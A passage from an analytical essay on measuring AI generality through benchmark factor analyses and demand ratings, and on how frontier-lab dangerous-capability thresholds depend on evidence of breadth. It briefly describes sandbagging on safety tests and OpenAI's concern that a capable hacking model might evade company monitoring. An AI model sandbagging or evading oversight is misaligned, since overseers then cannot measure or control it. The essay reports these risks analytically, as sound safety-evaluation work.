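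Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) uses principal component analysis to look for the structure behind such correlations. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds further sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones and accounting for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

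The largest component accounted for about half of the variation. All the weights that Epoch AI lists for it are positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model that rates highly on this component is good at most things. To see what "half" means, suppose that *k* benchmarks have equally spread scores and that every pair has the same correlation *r*. The largest component's share of the variation is then

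(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

With 30 benchmarks, a share of one half corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48. The benchmarks overlap a good deal, but narrower abilities, specific advantages and noise can still account for much of the variation.

The next component was only slightly bigger than random data would produce. It had positive weights on benchmarks in which a model does office work, operates a computer or plays the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on visual tasks and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Claude and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

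Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated them from the scores of the five most similar models. This common technique may exaggerate the largest component. If models that resemble each other on known benchmarks get similar estimates on the rest, some of the apparent agreement between benchmarks comes from the estimates.

### What a common factor can and cannot show

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities someone has. Correlations describe a group of test-takers, so they depend on who is in the group. A model's high score on a benchmark is therefore not necessarily evidence that it has a single general ability.

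Suppose five general models score 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on a puzzle benchmark, and each gets the same score on a programming benchmark. The correlation between the two benchmarks is 1. Then five puzzle specialists join the group, with the same five puzzle scores but zero on programming. The correlation falls to 0.44, although none of the general models has changed. A puzzle score of 90% predicted a programming score of 90% in the original group, but among all ten models, one with that puzzle score could have either 90% or zero on programming.

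The models in the published analyses resemble the first group, since almost all of them are general language models. The correlations in those analyses are a reasonable basis for predicting what Argon can do from its puzzle score, but not what Fields Model can do, because it doesn't belong to that group.

A common factor can also miss the abilities that distinguish a specialist from a general model. The ADeLe Team, researchers who have developed a rival method, points out that the analysis won't find an ability shared by nearly all the models in a group, because it can't explain differences between them. Nearly every general model can write an English sentence, for example, but NVARC can't. The team also notes that earlier studies disagree about the number of factors. One found three, another found one, and Epoch AI found two. The team attributes this mainly to changes in the models and to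 narrow sets of benchmarks.

Scores on different benchmarks can also be correlated because models improve over time. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size is correlated with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any benchmark, even if progress on each has a separate cause. Epoch AI acknowledges that, for this reason, correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks with results from a wide range of release dates. Comparisons of models released within a few months of each other can vary much more from one benchmark to another, as the comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and Argon did between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

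#### "Deep" and "contingent" generality

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

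Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the resulting models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data might be stronger evidence, since they would need less of this data if skills transferred freely. But skills learned from specialized data might also transfer well, so the spending is not conclusive.

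In an extreme version of the contingent world, developers would improve only benchmark scores. Epoch AI says that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate some models, and that some evidence suggests open-weight developers do this more aggressively. If a developer had prepared equally for every benchmark in the index, an evaluator could not detect this from the residuals. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that the index measures a propensity to score well on benchmarks, which may be a distorted reflection of capability.

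Dhar and colleagues see no need to assume a hidden ability, and they could reply that the cause of a model's success doesn't matter. This is a good answer for a customer whose work resembles the tested tasks, but it is less helpful for someone with an unusual task, who needs a reason to expect that success on the tested tasks will carry over.

### Rating what each task demands

An evaluator can decide in advance which abilities matter and rate how much of each a question requires, instead of looking for common factors. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026) introduces 18 scales for this. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A nineteenth number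 measures how hard the answer is to guess.

Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. In one story, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for reasoning about quantities.

The method has three main steps:

1. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.
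2. Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure one ability at a given level, they used only questions whose other demands were no higher than that level, so that a failure was less likely to have another cause.
3. They fitted a curve of success against demand. A model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

These measurements don't depend on which other models take the test. They can also explain why one model gets very different scores on benchmarks that supposedly test the same thing. In the 2026 version, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a small reasoning model from DeepSeek with abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in forming abstractions. Typical GSM8K problems require levels of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model solves 90.5% of that benchmark. The hard olympiad problems in OlymMATH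 typically require levels around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model solves 13.3% of them.

The ratings also showed that benchmarks often measure something other than what their names suggest. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but its questions varied most in how much attention a model needed to find the relevant details. None of the benchmarks Zhou and colleagues examined covered a wide range of the intended demands while keeping other demands low. A model may therefore score unusually high because of an ability the benchmark was not meant to test.

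### Predicting results on new tasks

The best way to answer doubts about a general ability is to use it to predict something new. Ho and colleagues tried this with METR's *time horizon*, which is the time people need for the tasks a model can complete at a chosen success rate. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for predictions from single benchmarks.

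Combining benchmarks therefore seems to measure something that most single scores don't. But time horizons have also grown steadily, so release date alone might predict them quite well. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a harder test.

Zhou and colleagues predicted whether a language model would answer a given question correctly. For each model, they trained a small statistical program on the demand ratings and the model's right and wrong answers. They tested the program on questions from familiar tasks, and from tasks and whole benchmarks left out of training. For comparison, they trained other programs on the text of the questions.

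The table gives the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen question the model got right as more likely to be answered correctly than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.50. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Prediction based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
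| Question text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, reduced to average word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average score does no better than guessing because it gives every question the same chance of success. The demand ratings lose some accuracy on new benchmarks but hold up better than the alternatives, which is good evidence that the ratings capture abilities that matter in more than one benchmark. Because the predictions use many separate ratings, their accuracy isn't evidence of a single general ability.

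The results are less encouraging for reasoning models, which became the norm soon afterwards. The figure fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for the reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. Models in late 2026 are far more capable than o1, so this shortage is presumably much worse now. The ADeLe Team, which includes the method's developers, has called for new versions to keep up.

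#### Would this work for a specialist?

All 15 models in the study were language models, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work for a system like Fields Model. The method could work in principle, since the profile uses only the system's own results, but Fields Model may not be able to answer anything except grid puzzles. If it solved puzzles that demanded a high level of abstraction, it would appear to have a high ability in abstraction. An evaluator might then wrongly predict that it would solve a problem about family trees that demanded the same level.

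This is the same problem as in the equation with *g* and *s*. When every question about an ability comes from one benchmark, an evaluator can't tell skill at the benchmark from the ability itself. To distinguish them, the evaluator needs questions with the same demands from several unrelated sources, in formats the system can accept.

For general models, Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained on, and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. A rise would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so a search for surprising failures would tend to find them even if they were rare.

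Whether Argon's abilities have a common source would affect how far someone could rely on it outside the tasks Google prepared it for. If they do, its scores in many domains are evidence that it will handle a new one. If Google had to develop each ability separately, the scores are weaker evidence about a domain that Google had no reason to work on.

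## What evidence of generality dangerous-capability thresholds need

Developers of general models face the same uncertainty when the new domain could be dangerous, such as making weapons or attacking computer networks. They can't test a model on every harmful task. Instead, several have set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Some thresholds concern a single harmful ability and others concern a wide range of work, so a score that shows a model has reached one threshold may be nearly useless for judging whether it has reached another.

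### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and even during development for models at the Critical level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, define their own levels. The table paraphrases the thresholds for biology, cyberattack and AI research.

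| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, or replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would need for a new one | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
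| Cyberattack | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | High: is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. Critical: automates AI research fully, which a superhuman research agent or a sustained fivefold speed-up would show | Could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could replace any Google team that works on improving AI |

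These wordings may change. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI plans to change its framework to reflect more capable models.

### One ability or a wide range of work

Several of these thresholds have two conditions joined by "or", so a model has to meet only one. A model can reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattack by automating whole operations, or just by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. A specialized system could meet the second condition without being able to do anything else.

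An evaluator would need evidence about many kinds of work to show that a system could replace Anthropic's research staff. The staff choose experiments, write code, watch training runs and decide what the results mean, so a system that wrote excellent code but couldn't interpret a result wouldn't replace them.

Most of the other thresholds concern a complete job within one field. Anthropic's first weapons threshold covers both making a weapon and using it. One of OpenAI's Critical conditions for cyberattack also requires success against "many" hardened systems, so a program that could break into only one would not qualify.

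| What the threshold concerns | Example | Evidence that a model has reached it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One harmful ability | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Reliable success at that ability on realistic targets |
| A complete job in one field | Running a whole cyber operation | Success at every step that the user can't do |
| A wide range of work | Replacing a company's research staff | Success at nearly everything the staff do |

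A few thresholds measure a result, so they don't require evidence of breadth. If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it doesn't matter how many kinds of research task it can do. Google also has a practical reason to use its own progress as evidence, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into speeding up AI research. Outsiders might, however, try much harder than Google's evaluators to get dangerous help from a model.

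### Generality in EU law

The EU AI Act makes generality a legal test. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*). The definition doesn't specify a score or number of tasks.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. Size alone is not enough, so the definition excludes, for example, large models trained only to transcribe speech, to play chess or video games, or to model the weather.

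Argon would easily pass this test. Fields Model probably wouldn't if it can only solve grid puzzles, despite its 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. But if it contains an open-weight general model, that model might pass by itself.

Wang and colleagues would still call a general model general after someone had fine-tuned it for one task. By that standard, NVARC's main network is general-purpose because it began as Qwen3, even though it can no longer output English. A model's origin matters for safety because someone who restored the network's missing vocabulary might recover abilities that the ARC system never showed.

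The EU's test determines which developers have legal duties, while the companies' thresholds determine when a particular model needs more protection. OpenAI has a separate document for legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the law's thresholds for computing power. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those thresholds.

### Showing presence and showing absence

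An evaluator needs different evidence to show that a danger exists than to show that it doesn't. The argument has five steps:

1. A dangerous ability is within an attacker's reach if the attacker can obtain or build some system that has it.
2. One working system is therefore enough to show that the ability is reachable, however specialized the system is.
3. The ability is out of reach only if every system the attacker could obtain or build would fail.
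4. A low score covers only the model, harness, budget and tasks in the test.
5. To show absence, an evaluator therefore needs low scores that persist across different tasks, harnesses and levels of *elicitation*, the effort to bring out a model's best performance.

A specialized system's success is therefore strong evidence that an ability can be achieved, but weak evidence that the model inside the system has it on its own.

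In symbols, let *S*(*M*, *h*, *e*) be the score of model *M* with harness *h* and elicitation effort *e*. The danger depends on

max *S*(*M*, *h*, *e*),

taken over all the harnesses and levels of effort that an attacker could manage. Each test gives one value of *S*, which can't be higher than the maximum but may be far below it. OpenAI accordingly treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

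Chance makes it even harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that succeeds at a harmful task 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts in a test. If attempts are independent and failures have no consequences, an attacker who runs the model 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success.

#### Does one working system really prove the danger?

The second step holds for thresholds about one ability but fails for broader ones, because a system that finds flaws in one type of software doesn't show that any system can replace a research staff. Even for a single ability, an evaluator should ask who did the engineering, whether an attacker could repeat it, and whether the system still works on a new target.

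If security experts supplied the hard part by hand, the system may still work without its AI model. In that case the danger is real, but it doesn't come from the model. This matters because the companies' biology thresholds are based on what a model adds. OpenAI compares a novice's results with what the tools of 2021 would allow, and Google compares them with a world without generative AI.

Whether an attacker could repeat the engineering depends on the attacker's skills and resources. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to specify the tools, skills and resources that an attack requires, for attackers ranging from novices to advanced hacking groups. A novice can't build a system that takes experts months, but can copy it if the experts publish their code. The difficulty of building a specialized system therefore offers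 little protection once the system is public.

Specialized hacking systems often do badly when the target changes. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers, mostly on AI systems for authorized attacks that test a network's defences. It found that systems designed for one domain were more efficient, but the gains stayed largely within narrow classes of task. Most benchmarks record only success or failure, which can't distinguish real ability from a good fit to the test. In one benchmark, CTFusion, researchers detected 71 cases of memorization, and the success rate fell by 29% when they removed them. A frozen system's score on new targets, as in a transfer test, would be better evidence of generality.

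#### How hard must an evaluator try?

Evaluators can't try every harness, so they can't fully meet the standard in the fifth step. In practice, they try to match the best that a likely attacker could do. OpenAI tests at the highest-capability settings, with the best available harnesses and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, it should also fine-tune the model during testing, because attackers will be able to do the same.

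This effort matters because a poor setup can make a capable model score zero. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, a better harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy's web page that some of its dangerous-capability evaluations in 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps and picking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. That may be right, but the missing techniques were well known and easy to apply, and a determined attacker would have used them.

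A developer also has an incentive to stop early, since a low score can spare it the cost of safeguards. The model could also cause errors by *sandbagging*, which means performing worse on a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI is studying this problem. If an evaluator can't overcome it with better elicitation, OpenAI's framework calls for a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability instead of the measured score.

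### When a developer can't rule out a danger

In August 2026, OpenAI had to act before it had proof of whether Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. Early tests showed large gains, and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that level. OpenAI had placed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at High.

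OpenAI then paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. That month it also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a hold on its largest planned training run. It attributed these delays partly to a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

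On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had waited for that evidence, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls. Some of the delay would have been unnecessary if Astra had been less capable.

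Anthropic faced the same problem with AI research in February 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a research threshold in an earlier version of its policy, but found that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which the policy would have required it to address if the model had crossed the threshold.

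Applying safeguards because a model might have a dangerous ability is sensible when the burden of the safeguards is far smaller than the harm they prevent. This approach becomes harder to sustain as models improve, because developers will be able to rule out fewer dangerous abilities. If every new model might have crossed a threshold, the threshold no longer helps developers decide which models need the most protection. Developers then need positive evidence of what each model can do and how broadly its abilities apply.

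### A job with five steps

Breadth matters most when a system has to finish a whole job alone. Suppose a job has five steps, all of them necessary, and a system's chances at each step are independent. Its chance of finishing is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

Two systems can have the same average over the steps and very different chances of finishing.

| System | Success at each step | Average | Finishes alone | Finishes if a person does the fifth step |
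| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 80% at all five | 80% | 33% | 41% |
| Uneven | 100% at four, 0% at the fifth | 80% | 0% | 100% |

For a given average, the product is largest when all the rates are equal. An evaluator worried about a system acting alone should therefore consider the even system more dangerous. Its advantage would grow if it could detect its failures and try each step up to three times, because it would then finish 96% of jobs while the uneven system would still finish none. But a real attack may not allow retries, since one failed step could alert the defenders.

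The last column reverses the order because a person who can do only the fifth step gets more from the uneven system, which is certain to finish with that person's help. Whether a system crosses a threshold about helping people can therefore depend on how well its strengths match the gaps in an attacker's skills. An evaluator needs a score for each step and a description of the attacker, not just an average score.

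#### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how unevenly its coding agents handle research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the estimates. In October, agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

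Five independent tasks, each with a 46% success rate, would all succeed only 2% of the time. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for real projects. EconoTimes also reports that agents completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If such a task were two shorter ones in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, the expected rate would be 21%.

Agents may do better than this because they notice and fix some of their own mistakes. Success may also depend more on the kind of work than on its length, in which case an agent that can do two hours of one kind of work can usually do four. The gap between 79% and 25% fits the second explanation, which would make these agents somewhat like the uneven system. But the gap doesn't prove it, because the two types of task may also differ in length or difficulty.

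Uneven ability also limits how much AI can speed up research. If agents did a share *f* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. If *f* were 0.46, it would go 1.9 times as fast. The fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold would require *f* to be at least 0.8, and more if agents took time or people had to check their work. Agents that were perfect at half of the work and useless at the other half could at most double the speed.

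OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern". This system can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The 46% covers only tasks that people had already defined, so even a rise to 100% wouldn't show that OpenAI's agents could replace its researchers.

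Anthropic's threshold also includes a cost limit, so a replacement for its staff counts only if it costs no more than about five times as much as they do. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. Whether that is expensive depends on how many people's work the agents do.

### Two comparisons

#### Cybersecurity

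The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, held its final in August 2025. Seven teams entered automated systems to find and repair flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source software. Together, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers hadn't planted.

These were specialized systems, though they used general language models along with older software-testing tools. The figure of 54 combines all their results, so it overstates what any single entry could do. It was still strong evidence that AI systems could find flaws automatically in 2025, at least when expert teams had time to prepare them. The finalists also agreed to publish their code, which helps defenders but makes it easier for attackers to repeat the engineering.

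General models have since improved quickly. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that they completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In November 2025, the institute estimated that their cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth per year. In February 2026, it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth per year. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend. A new Claude Mythos model also became the first to clear all of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

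The scores from the contest and the simulations aren't comparable, and they relate to different parts of OpenAI's thresholds. The contest tested something close to one ability, finding flaws, though the goal was to repair them instead of attack. The simulations are better evidence about carrying out a whole operation. Neither alone would show that a system had reached the Critical level, which concerns many hardened real-world systems.

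Mythos Preview appeared about eight months after the contest, so a government that had dismissed the contest because its entries were specialized would have lost much of that warning time. But the entries didn't prove that the models inside them could mount attacks unaided, because the contest didn't test that.

#### Biology

The most capable biological models can be far narrower than the contest's entries. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of a Nobel Prize, but it can't answer a question in English. A general assistant may be much worse at predicting a protein's shape but able to explain a method, find a paper and help when something goes wrong.

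OpenAI tests its models on information from five stages of creating a biological threat. A specialized model might be better than any expert at part of one stage but useless at the others, so it would do little for a novice who couldn't do the rest of the work. A general assistant with moderate ability at every stage could help that novice more, so evidence of breadth is essential for OpenAI's High threshold.

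For the Critical threshold, OpenAI considers what an expert could do with a model's help. An expert may already manage most of the stages and lack just one thing, so a narrow model that supplied it could be more dangerous than an assistant with a much higher average score. Anthropic's second threshold similarly concerns a well-funded team that lacks rare expertise, but the team must be able to complete the whole process with the model's help.

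If a general assistant can operate specialized software, its score without that software underestimates what the two can do together. OpenAI allows for this by including models connected to tools and equipment in its Critical threshold. To show that a danger is absent, an evaluator should therefore give the assistant any specialized tools that an attacker could get.

### Is generality the right trigger?

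Some critics think that rules should not depend on generality, because narrow tools can also do great harm. Wang and colleagues make a related argument about regulating general-purpose models. The same model can write a children's story, screen job applicants or help with computer code, and these uses share little except technical features such as the model's size, which are easy to measure but often poor guides to harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules aimed at general models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and recommend regulating uses and their effects instead.

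The opposite view is that general models deserve extra attention because they carry risk into many fields and reach many kinds of user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's argument about risks that cross sectors supports this view, as does the fact that dangerous abilities can reinforce one another. OpenAI warns that a model that can hack well and act alone for long periods might evade the company's monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. A system that could only find software flaws would be less likely to do this. Google also notes that theft of a highly capable model increases the chance that someone will misuse it to achieve other dangerous capabilities.

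One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns misaligned systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Companies are more likely to give that access to a model that can do many jobs than to one that only solves puzzles.

Wang and colleagues write that evaluators can test most of what a task-specific system will do, because they know its purpose and what inputs to expect. They can't do this for a general model, and the link between a benchmark and a real task is often weak. This supports regulating particular uses, where evaluators know what to test. But it also gives regulators another reason to treat general models differently. A low score on one dangerous task is less reassuring for a general model, because its developer can't anticipate all the ways people will use it.

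Generality therefore seems more useful for deciding how widely to test a model than for deciding whether it is dangerous. A general model needs tests in many fields even if it shows no signs of danger, while a narrow one may need strict safeguards after a single test in its own field. The EU's definition works reasonably well for deciding how widely to test, but it can miss a dangerous narrow model. For example, a university that published a powerful protein-design model might fall outside the general-purpose rules, and the AI companies' frameworks wouldn't apply to it either. Rules for that case would have to address biology specifically, regardless of how little else the model could do.
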